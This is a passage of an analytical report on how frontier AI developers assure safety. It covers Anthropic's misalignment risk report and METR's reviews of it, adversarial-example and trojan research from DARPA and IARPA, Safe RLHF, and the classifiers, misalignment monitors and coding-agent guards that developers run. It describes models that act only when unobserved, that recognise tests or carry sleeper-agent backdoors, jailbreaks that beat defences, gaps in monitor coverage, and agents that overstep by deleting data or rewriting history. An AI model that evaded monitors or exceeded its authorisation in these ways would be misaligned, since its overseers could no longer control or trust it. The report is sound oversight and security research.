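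The dependence is easy to see in part of Claim 5. Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably make many harmful attempts, that many of these would happen where the company monitors, that monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then act. Suppose there are 20 attempts, 80% of them in monitored places, and a monitor catches 30% of those. Each attempt then has a 24% chance of discovery, and the chance of catching at least one is

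1 − 0.76²⁰ ≈ 99.6%

These figures are invented, but they show why the argument is attractive. Suppose the model acts only when it expects to escape notice, so each attempt has a 1% chance of discovery. The chance of catching at least one of 20 attempts then falls to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

Claim 3 has a similar weakness. Anthropic supports it with experience from earlier models, experiments that deliberately trained models to be misaligned, an analysis of the actual training and an assessment of the models' behaviour. Anthropic judges severe and widespread misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each line of evidence alone, and "very unlikely" on all four together. This is reasonable if the four are largely independent. For example, if each cuts the odds of misalignment by a factor of three, together they cut them by a factor of 81. But a model that can hide its behaviour could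 undermine several of them at once, and the combined factor might then be closer to three.

Anthropic's own list of limitations includes several possible defeaters: stronger covert abilities than the company believes, sudden changes as models grow, models that recognise tests more often than expected, and misalignment that appears only in rare situations. The company also had Claude review the assessment, which may catch errors of logic but is weak evidence about whether Claude can be trusted.

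In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz points to a case where agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored and unrestricted. One such lapse does not refute Claim 5, but it shows that the share of activity under monitoring should be measured rather than assumed.

Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "low". The previous rating was "very low", and the company raised it because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

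### The reviewers' different reason

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication process.

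METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It put less weight on the safeguards and on training the models to behave well. In the 2024 proposals' terms, Anthropic had combined arguments from inability, control and trustworthiness, while METR relied mostly on inability. Jurkovic and colleagues found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version gave them a lower opinion of the company's monitoring than the public evidence did.

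The doubt about detection matters most for the next model. As in the June test, a good assessment is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would receive nearly the same one. An argument that rests on a model's inability stops holding as models improve, so METR's agreement about the models of July 2026 cannot simply carry over to their successors.

METR has now reached this kind of split verdict several times:

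| METR's review | Subject | Verdict on the risk | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, as Anthropic concluded | The model may have recognised that it was in a test |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Very low, as Anthropic concluded | The evidence presented was inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in the July 2026 models | Probably low, as Anthropic concluded | The methods might not detect a higher risk |
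| November 2026 | Automated research by the July 2026 models | Low, as Anthropic concluded | The models may already have crossed an early warning threshold |

The reviewers often needed evidence from elsewhere to agree. In March, METR (2026) relied partly on the fact that Opus 4.6 had already been in use for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the original report. It agreed because further tests, and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research, suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough. A safety case is supposed to contain the evidence for its conclusion, so this one failed by that standard, even though its conclusion was probably right.

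### Objections and replies

The oldest objection to safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed serious hazards. The engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that asking people to prove a system is safe encourages this mistake, and that they should look for ways it is unsafe instead.

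Defenders reply by pointing to the search for defeaters and to independent review. METR's work supports the case for independent review, since METR found problems that Anthropic had not. In the March review, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about whether the alignment assessment could be trusted if the model knew it was being tested. But reviewers depend on what the developer shares. METR had much more access for the November review, yet its accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could help competitors.

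Other critics worry that a neat structure makes weak evidence look rigorous. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA showed in 2017 that proposed methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument can give implausible results, and found little evidence that any of them was reliable in practice. Their criticism applies to calculations such as the German carmakers' combined probability ranges. Verbal arguments can also mislead. Anthropic's February 2026 report cited a survey of how its staff used its models as evidence about automated research. METR found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

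Such an error is hard to find without access to the evidence and a clear statement of what it supports, so this example also counts in favour of structured arguments. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, still thinks that talk of verifying safety cases is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or refute, and that no settled methods exist for measuring the risk. She therefore thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence. The AI Security Institute's sketches partly answer her objection because they help researchers decide which evidence to produce, but they do not make the companies' existing claims more precise.

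The lack of an agreed threshold is harder to answer. British safety regulators treat a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the highest an industrial hazard may impose on a member of the public, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Frontier AI has no equivalent, so readers cannot tell what a "low" risk rating permits or which rating would stop a release. Axios reported that Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" without broadly slowing its development. Anthropic does have thresholds for automated research, but the August report also updated one of them. METR considers it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models had crossed the early warning threshold by July.

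It is also unclear what a company must do when it cannot make its safety case. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's revised safety policy dropped its commitments to slow down or stop on its own in that situation. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the revision as necessary for flexibility. Offshore operators, by contrast, may not run a platform in British waters until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

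Safety cases as a general method have reached level 3, routine use. Anthropic has published four such arguments since October 2025, and the AI Security Institute has made safety cases part of its research. Level 4 requires a release that depended on the argument. Anthropic's pilot does not meet this requirement because it covered models that customers were already using. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework provides for a safety case review before the launch of a model that reaches certain capability thresholds, which would qualify if the company would withhold a model that failed the review. The public programmes' own results have been adopted less. Assurance 2.0, with its DARPA-funded tools, is at level 2 through the work of Barrett and colleagues. Assured Autonomy's dynamic assurance cases closely resemble later frontier proposals, but there is no clear evidence that those proposals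 drew on them.

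## What came of the public programmes on attacks, hidden triggers and explanation?

The US government also paid for research on weaknesses that trained models share, whether they steer a vehicle or answer questions. DARPA's GARD programme studied inputs designed to fool a model, and its Explainable AI programme studied how to show people why a model made a decision. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran TrojAI, which looked for harmful behaviour hidden in a model during training. Work on language models has drawn on some of the findings and researchers, but there is little sign that frontier developers use the programmes' software.

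### Small changes, large errors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often in ways a person would hardly notice, so that a model gets it wrong. DARPA (2019) described a stop sign that people could still read easily but a self-driving car's model misclassified as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose the taxiing drone's network estimated its distance from the centreline by adding up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If random noise raises or lowers every pixel by 0.02, most of the effects cancel out, and the estimate typically moves by about 0.02 metres. An attacker who knows the weights can raise the pixels with positive weights and lower the others, so that every change pushes the estimate the same way:

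10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2 metres

The attacker's changes are no bigger than the noise, but their effect is 100 times as large. Real networks are more complicated, but many behave roughly like this one when the changes are small. A network can therefore pass thousands of tests with random noise and still be easy to fool.

### Why defences kept failing

DARPA announced GARD in February 2019. Intel and Georgia Tech led one of the teams together, and Intel described its part as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. According to DARPA's *GARD*, existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and the usual ways of evaluating them had little to do with security.

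Suppose the drone's designers round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the network sees it. Many attack programs look for a harmful change by calculating how the model's error responds to each pixel. With rounding, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the calculation gives no direction to search in and the attack fails. The defence scores very well in this test, but the network behind it may be as fragile as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave that step out of the calculation, then check which of the resulting changes still work when the pixels are rounded.

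In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference relied on this kind of effect, and they broke six completely and one partly. A defence's score depends heavily on how hard the tester tried to break it. Mathematical guarantees, such as those from randomised smoothing, avoid this problem because they cover every sufficiently small change, including those nobody has thought of.

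GARD's response was to make testing easier to repeat and to teach people to do it better. Its main tools were:

- **Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART).** This software library contains attacks that fool a finished model, corrupt its training, copy it, or reveal information about its training data. It also contains defences. ART began outside GARD, which then paid to improve it, according to DARPA (2021).
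- **Armory.** Researchers use this test platform to run a defence against known attacks in a realistic scenario, then change the scenario and run it again.
- **APRICOT.** This set of images is for testing whether printed patches, placed in real scenes, can fool a model that detects objects.
- **Google's self-study exercises.** These are "test dummies" based on common ideas for defences, which researchers can practise breaking.

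With ART and Armory, two laboratories can compare their defences under the same conditions. But a library of known attacks cannot include attacks designed for a new defence, and a developer could tune a defence to withstand the attacks in the library. The self-study exercises address these problems more directly. ExecutiveGov (2021) reported that GARD's manager wanted researchers to learn to avoid common mistakes that weaken defences. In MeriTalk, he compared open testing to cryptography, where methods improve because anyone may try to break them.

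Researchers have since applied the lesson about adaptive attackers to frontier AI. In 2025 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences meant to stop language models from obeying harmful requests or instructions hidden in documents. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the developers of many had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive testing is therefore at level 2 at least. It reached that level through findings and people, and only part of the credit belongs to GARD because the 2018 study came first. ART and Armory are at level 1. Researchers cite these tools, but their developers built them mainly for other kinds of model.

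In 2023 Andy Zou, Carlini, Zico Kolter and colleagues published a well-known attack on language models, which searches automatically for text that makes a model ignore its safety training. They thanked DARPA for funding, but the agreement they cited has a number from fiscal 2015, four years before GARD. The acknowledgement is therefore evidence that DARPA supported the researchers, but not that GARD did.

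### Looking for hidden triggers

A trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour that someone plants in a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model otherwise behaves normally, so the attack may go unnoticed until it has done damage (Mazeika, 2023). For example, an attacker might slip pictures with a yellow square into the drone's training data and label them with the wrong position. The drone would then taxi correctly until someone put a yellow square beside the runway.

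In May 2019, IARPA called for proposals on detecting trojans, and its TrojAI programme started in 2020. An extension in 2022 added more types of model and the task of removing trojans. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the test design. Evaluators led by the US standards agency NIST trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The research teams received some of the models for practice and then submitted detectors, which NIST ran on models the teams had never seen.

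The teams developed two main methods. Weight analysis calculates statistics from the numbers inside a model and compares them with those of known clean and trojaned models. It is fast, but becomes much less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for a small change that makes many different inputs produce the same wrong answer. A small patch may be enough to make a trojaned network misread every stop sign, while a clean network might be fooled only if half of each sign were repainted. Trigger inversion takes far more computing than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method.

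The table shows the best results with trigger inversion in six of the rounds. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Type of model | Round | Models in test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Classifiers of positive and negative text | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
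| Object detectors | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

These are strong results, but they come from tests in which about half of the models had trojans. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a test like TrojAI's, about 90% of its alarms would be correct. In a public collection where one model in 1,000 has a trojan, fewer than 1% would be correct, because there are so many more clean models to flag by mistake.

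Clean models can also have what Reese and colleagues call "natural" trojans. A network that has nearly always seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector may falsely flag this shortcut as sabotage. Finding such a shortcut can still be useful, since an attacker could exploit it.

### The perfect score on language models

The evaluators made the language models in the April 2024 round by further training existing public models, because training new ones would have cost too much. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this makes detection considerably easier when a detector can check for odd differences from the original model. A frontier developer who trains a model from scratch has no clean original to compare it with.

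The triggers also worked more than 95% of the time. Evaluators took the four detectors with perfect scores and tested them on 12 models whose triggers were less reliable. The results varied widely, and the worst was roughly as good as guessing. But in an earlier round on question answering, weaker triggers had lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

Weak triggers matter because an attacker can often try more than once. If a trigger works only 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

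Reese and colleagues describe hidden triggers in large language models as an unsolved security problem. A trigger can be an abstract topic or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase, and there are too many possible texts to search. Their tests covered models with up to 9 billion parameters, and they list larger frontier models, reasoning models and agents among the gaps. Detection also has a theoretical limit. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient test will find.

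The research also depended on access to the model. Kristopher Reese, the programme's manager, told AFCEA, a professional association for defence and intelligence technology, that the researchers assumed they could examine a model's weights. A frontier developer can do this with its own model, but a customer who uses the model over the internet usually can't.

### Removing a trojan

Throwing away a trojaned model can be expensive, so the later rounds also tested repairs. TrojAI scored them by a measure called fidelity:

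fidelity = (share of the trigger's success removed) × (share of normal performance kept)

A repair that cuts the trigger's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81% has a fidelity of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A method from the research institute SRI reached at least 0.94 on image classifiers. It learned to correct a model's internal signals by training on 288 other networks, half of them trojaned.

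Language models were much harder to repair. On a leaderboard from December 2024, the best fidelity was 0.52, compared with 0.45 for an entry under the name of NIST's example software. After the best repair, the triggers still worked 66% of the time on average. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can be certain a repaired model is completely clean.

Much of TrojAI's work on language models followed research from elsewhere. Reese and colleagues discuss *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Anthropic and others in which backdoors deliberately planted in language models persisted through standard safety training. In this case, a frontier developer influenced the public programme. TrojAI's evaluators later found that simple classifiers can detect trojan behaviour from a language model's internal signals, often best in the early to middle layers. Anthropic had published a similar result for its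 sleeper agents in 2024, but there is no clear evidence that either group got the idea from the other.

TrojAI's detection methods have reached level 2, because its own teams adapted them for language models. Other researchers can use the programme's public test models and findings, although Reese and colleagues admit they had hoped for more outside involvement. There is no evidence that any frontier developer screens its models with a TrojAI detector.

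### When explanations help

DARPA launched its Explainable AI programme in May 2017. It ran until 2021 and aimed to help users understand, trust and manage AI systems, according to Clancey in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*. Its teams developed new kinds of explanation and tested them in user studies with thousands of participants.

In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning and three colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations helped users do better when the task was hard enough for them to need the AI's advice, but reading the explanations took effort, which could cancel out the benefit. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong.

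One of the funded teams compared two kinds of explanation for an AI that played a strategy game. The first highlighted the parts of the game that had influenced a decision, and the second showed which rewards the AI predicted. Participants saw one kind, both or neither, and no version was clearly the best. Some later studies by other researchers found that explanations improved people's decisions, while others found almost no effect or a negative one.

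A convincing explanation can also lead people to trust a system too much. Suppose the taxiing drone highlights the painted line in its camera image while its position estimate is 3 metres off. The operator may feel reassured because the drone seems to be using the right part of the image. An explanation needs a separate test of whether people can use it to tell good decisions from bad ones.

### From image networks to language models

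The programme's best-documented link to frontier AI research concerns individual neurons. In *Network Dissection* (2017), David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues at MIT asked what each neuron in an image network responds to:

1. They showed the network many images in which people had marked objects, materials and colours.
2. For each neuron, they recorded the parts of the images where it was most active.
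3. They measured how well these parts overlapped with each marked concept.
4. They labelled the neuron with the best-matching concept if the overlap was above a threshold.

Overlap is the area that both share divided by the area that either covers. If a neuron is active on 1,000 pixels, cars cover 1,500 and 500 pixels belong to both, the overlap is 500/2,000, or 0.25. The threshold for a label was only 0.04, so a neuron labelled "car" could also respond to other things.

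Bau and colleagues published this study the month before the Explainable AI programme began, and thanked other funders. The programme did fund some of the work that followed, including a 2020 paper in which Bau and colleagues switched off individual neurons to see what the network could no longer recognise or draw. Switching a neuron off gives better evidence of what it does than overlap alone, which could be a coincidence.

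OpenAI researchers cited *Network Dissection* in 2020 when they argued that neurons and the connections between them can be understood piece by piece. Bau later worked on language models and helped develop a method for finding where a model stores a fact and changing it. According to Reese and colleagues, other researchers then used such editing to plant trojans, so research that began as an effort to understand networks also led to a new way to attack them.

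This line of work is at level 2, and its influence came through findings and a researcher who moved from working on one type of model to the other. OpenAI's citation alone would be weak evidence of DARPA's influence, because the cited study predates the programme.

### SABER and attacks in the field

DARPA's newer programme, SABER, tests whether attacks that work in a laboratory also work on military vehicles. The attacker in the pixel example could change all 10,000 pixels at will, but outdoors would have to break into the camera system or put something in front of the lens. The attack would also have to work in rain and from different angles. DARPA's *SABER* states that nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, so the real risk is largely unknown.

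DARPA announced SABER in March 2025 as a 24-month programme with a single phase. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes the programme's goal as building an exemplary red team. The team's targets are autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years.

In exercises of at least seven days, the red team may combine altered objects, hacking and electronic warfare, as long as the attack affects the AI. The team's access will range from full knowledge of the model to almost none. DARPA will judge the attacks by how much they degrade the decisions of the vehicle and the person supervising it. This is more realistic than counting misread images, since a supervisor may notice a mistake in time.

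SABER is unlikely to contribute much to frontier AI directly. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes generative foundation models, the type that frontier developers build. The programme looks for vulnerabilities and does not develop defences, although the red team will share what it learns with the vehicles' operators. Participants in the exercises need a security clearance, and researchers need DARPA's approval before they publish. But DARPA told bidders that experience with attacking language models could be relevant, so SABER's red team may learn more from frontier red teams than it teaches them.

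## Which of the proofs, training methods and monitors do frontier AI developers use?

Frontier developers rely heavily on runtime monitors. Classifiers check requests, answers and agents' actions, and some releases depend on them. Developers also restrict agents with fixed rules, somewhat as a shield restricts a robot. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of their safeguards include no proofs about the models themselves and no formal limit on harm during training.

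### How the comparison works

The comparison covers six methods: formal verification, certified robustness (a proof that small changes to an input cannot alter the output), constrained learning, shielding, runtime monitoring and out-of-distribution detection. It draws on the account of safeguards in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the summary of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and articles in which each company explains its guards for coding agents. A method counts if a developer describes it under any name. If a developer does not describe it, the table gives the safeguard that does the most similar job.

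The companies' safety frameworks are less useful for identifying the techniques they use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has chapters on risk reports, external review and governance. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a set of protocols for detecting dangerous capabilities and preparing mitigations. These documents mostly set out when a company needs safeguards, so the comparison provides little information about Google DeepMind's techniques.

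Developers may also use methods they don't publish. OpenAI's card summarises an internal report and leaves out details that could help attackers. A gap in the table therefore means only that there is no public evidence that developers use the method.

| Method | Nearest equivalent | What the developers describe | Level of uptake | Link to research on autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Code review by AI | A second model reads and runs new code | Method 2, equivalent 3 | Likeness only |
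| Certified robustness | Adversarial training and red-teaming | Measured resistance to known and new attacks | Method 2, equivalent 3 | Some shared findings and researchers |
| Constrained learning | Penalties for unsafe behaviour | Training that penalises cheating and unauthorised actions | Method 2, equivalent 3 | Documented for Safe RLHF, not for the developers |
| Shielding | Sandboxes and approval guards | Fixed limits on files and networks, with a model judging exceptions | Method 2, equivalent 3 | Documented for AgentSpec, not for the developers |
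| Runtime monitoring | Classifiers | Automatic checks that can block an answer or pause an agent | 4 | Likeness only |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Classifiers trained on known harms | Alarms for harmful content, not for unfamiliar content | Method 2, equivalent 4 | Likeness only |

The first row shows how the same word can mean different things. OpenAI calls its automated code review a "practical output monitor". A reviewing model that can run the code may well find more bugs than one that only reads it, but running the code proves nothing about untested cases.

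None of the references in the Astra card comes from research on autonomous systems. This is only weak evidence against a link, because system cards, unlike research papers, cite few works. One link is through Nicholas Carlini, who helped show in 2018 how defences for image models fail and contributed to a 2026 article on Anthropic's guard for coding agents.

### Safe RLHF

The spread of constrained learning from robots to language models is well documented. In October 2023, Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University published Safe RLHF, a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training steers the language model towards answers with high predicted rewards. Each preference combines helpfulness and safety, so if one answer explains how to make a bomb and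 the other refuses, the rater has to decide how much each quality counts.

Dai and colleagues asked raters to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and trained two models on the results. One gives each answer a reward for being helpful. The other gives it a cost, which is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. Training then maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below a limit d. The multiplier λ sets the weight of cost against reward, as in the example of the drone that must not cut across the grass.

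Alpaca-7B, a small model from Stanford, gave harmful answers to 53% of the test prompts before this training and 2.5% after three rounds of it. People also rated the final model's answers as more helpful. Adjusting the penalty for harmful answers during training balanced helpfulness and safety better than keeping it fixed.

As with robots, the limit applies to an average, and negative costs make this worse. Suppose d is zero and the model gives three harmless answers with a cost of −1 each and one harmful answer with a cost of 3. The average is

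(−1 − 1 − 1 + 3) / 4 = 0

so the model meets the constraint. A stricter limit would help, but harmless answers could still make up for a harmful one. The costs are also a learned model's estimates, so a harmful answer that this model fails to recognise adds nothing to the total.

Several of the same researchers built Safety Gymnasium, the simulated robot tasks on which Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO. The link to robotics is therefore clear, but it is through Peking University rather than the American or British programmes.

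Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions Safe RLHF in the accounts compared here. Meta used a related idea in Llama 2, three months before Safe RLHF appeared. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and used the safety score alone when that score fell below 0.15 or the prompt was likely to provoke an unsafe answer. This rule chooses a score for each answer but sets no limit on the average safety score across answers. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during Astra's training. A penalty can work well, but without a stated limit, outsiders have nothing to check the result against.

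### Classifiers for requests and answers

GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking. With the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore scans conversations with it in two stages:

1. A fast classifier decides whether the content concerns cybersecurity, or biology and chemistry.
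2. If it does, a language model trained for this purpose compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it generates text. When the classifiers flag that a harmful answer is likely, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check has determined whether the flag was correct. OpenAI has to retrain these classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

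The camera monitor by Cai and Koutsoukos also used a second network to monitor the first, but it raised an alarm when an image was unfamiliar, whereas OpenAI's classifiers look for known kinds of harm. An alarm for unfamiliar requests would go off constantly in a chatbot, since people send it so many strange but harmless requests. The disadvantage of looking for known harms is that a new kind of attack may not resemble any of the training examples. In 2022, Jie Ren and colleagues at Google tried detecting unfamiliar inputs to language models. They measured how far an input was from the training data to decide when a summarising or translating model should decline to answer.

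Developers publish some error rates for their classifiers. In early 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that theirs cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased computation by about 24%. By January 2026, a version that also uses the model's activations refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

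The figures for Astra come from different tests, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. In another test, OpenAI's safeguards blocked 85% of high-risk hacking activity in their standard configuration. These tests are hard on purpose, so the figures don't mean that one in six dangerous requests gets an answer in normal use.

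None of these rates comes with a guarantee. A developer could use conformal prediction to set a classifier's false-alarm rate, much as Cai and Koutsoukos did, as long as future traffic resembles the calibration traffic. The method can't guarantee the rate of missed attacks, because attackers keep changing their requests until something works. For example, in OpenAI's automated test of Dots, its personal agents, none of 16,600 malicious emails led to a successful attack. Human testers still found weaknesses, although most of their attacks needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques.

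A classifier also has to be running, because its tested error rate doesn't apply to traffic it never checks. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, and revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risk.

### Monitors for misaligned agents

OpenAI also runs a monitor that looks for misalignment, such as an agent deleting data that the user didn't ask it to delete. The monitor reads the conversation, the agent's actions and its chain of thought (its written reasoning). If it finds a serious problem, it can pause or end the session.

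This monitor runs while the agent acts and does not approve each action first, so harm can occur before it steps in. The SOTER monitor for drones could hand over control in time because a drone's top speed limits how far it can travel between checks. An agent with the right password can delete a database in one command, and it has no comparable speed limit that could be used to calculate a safe margin.

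Monitoring coverage is also incomplete. OpenAI doesn't apply the monitor to Astra in one of its older programming interfaces, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests in the newer interface, the monitor can send an alert but can't link the requests into one session or pause that session. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes offline monitoring of most of the company's internal agent use. This can reveal a pattern of bad behaviour, but only after it has happened.

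Monitors have still reached level 4, and Anthropic provides the clearest evidence. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards. Fable has stricter safeguards, including classifiers, and is available to anyone. Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted people and organisations have direct access. The general release therefore depended on the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership used an internal safeguards report when deciding that Astra was ready for launch, though the public summary doesn't separate the monitors' contribution from that of refusal training and access controls.

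### Guards for coding agents

A coding agent runs commands on a user's computer, and by default a person has to approve the risky ones. Few people keep reading the permission prompts carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. Both companies now let a second model make most of these approval decisions.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. For most other actions, a fast classifier gives a yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. If it blocks an action, the same model checks the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. It checks the action against more than 20 rules, such as one against sending internal data outside, and checks whether the user authorised it. The classifier sees the user's messages and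 the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and turns to the user.

OpenAI's guard, Auto-review, checks an agent's actions only when they would leave the sandbox (a restricted environment on the computer). Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the guard, which denied seven. The agent found a safer way in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three.

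The share of dangerous actions that a guard stops depends greatly on the test:

| Guard | Test | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | Synthetic cases of hidden malicious instructions | 99.3% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic cases of an agent going too far | 90.3% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 94.3% |
| Auto mode | 1,053 dangerous commands in a study with human testers | 89% |
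| Auto mode | 52 real cases of an agent going too far | 83% |
| Auto mode | 142 dangerous actions in an outside stress test | 19% |

The guard missed 17% of the 52 real cases, which are the most informative about everyday use. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

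*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, on besthub.dev, reports the stress test, which varied how specific the instruction was, how much damage could result and how risky the task was. Earlier rules let 93 of the 253 actions through before they reached the classifier. The guard missed 70% of the dangerous actions among the rest. Claude Opus labelled the actions, with human checks, and people may disagree about what counts as dangerous in ambiguous cases. Even so, the result suggests that the guard is much weaker when the user's wishes are unclear.

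Even a guard that rarely raises false alarms can block more harmless actions than dangerous ones, because dangerous actions are also rare. Anthropic's guard blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff. Suppose an agent takes another 10,000 actions that need checking, ten of them dangerous. At the measured rates, the guard would block about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so only one block in six would be justified. This is tolerable because a blocked agent can usually try another way. A false alarm would cause more trouble if it stopped a drone in the middle of a runway.

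Without the guard, a tired person often has to approve the commands. In the study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the guard stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose files were at risk. But the gap is very large, and the share of dangerous commands they stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts.

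Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare its product with OpenAI's. None of 720 attacks with hidden instructions succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's models with the guard switched off, so nearly all the protection in this test came from the models. The 720 attacks were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, which makes them much weaker evidence than 720 different attacks. OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

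Trębacz and colleagues do not expect guards of this type ever to provide "deterministic guarantees". They accepted less certainty so that the guards could judge situations that no fixed rule describes.

### Sandboxes and fixed rules

The sandbox around an agent does use fixed rules, which apply whatever the agent tries to do. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, when its coding agent, Codex, runs on a user's computer, the operating system blocks network access and changes outside the project folder by default. OpenAI says that when Codex is used inside the company, it can reach expected websites but needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

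A sandbox is cruder than the shields described earlier, because it has no model of what an action will lead to. In the water tank example, it could only allow or forbid closing the valve, regardless of the water level.

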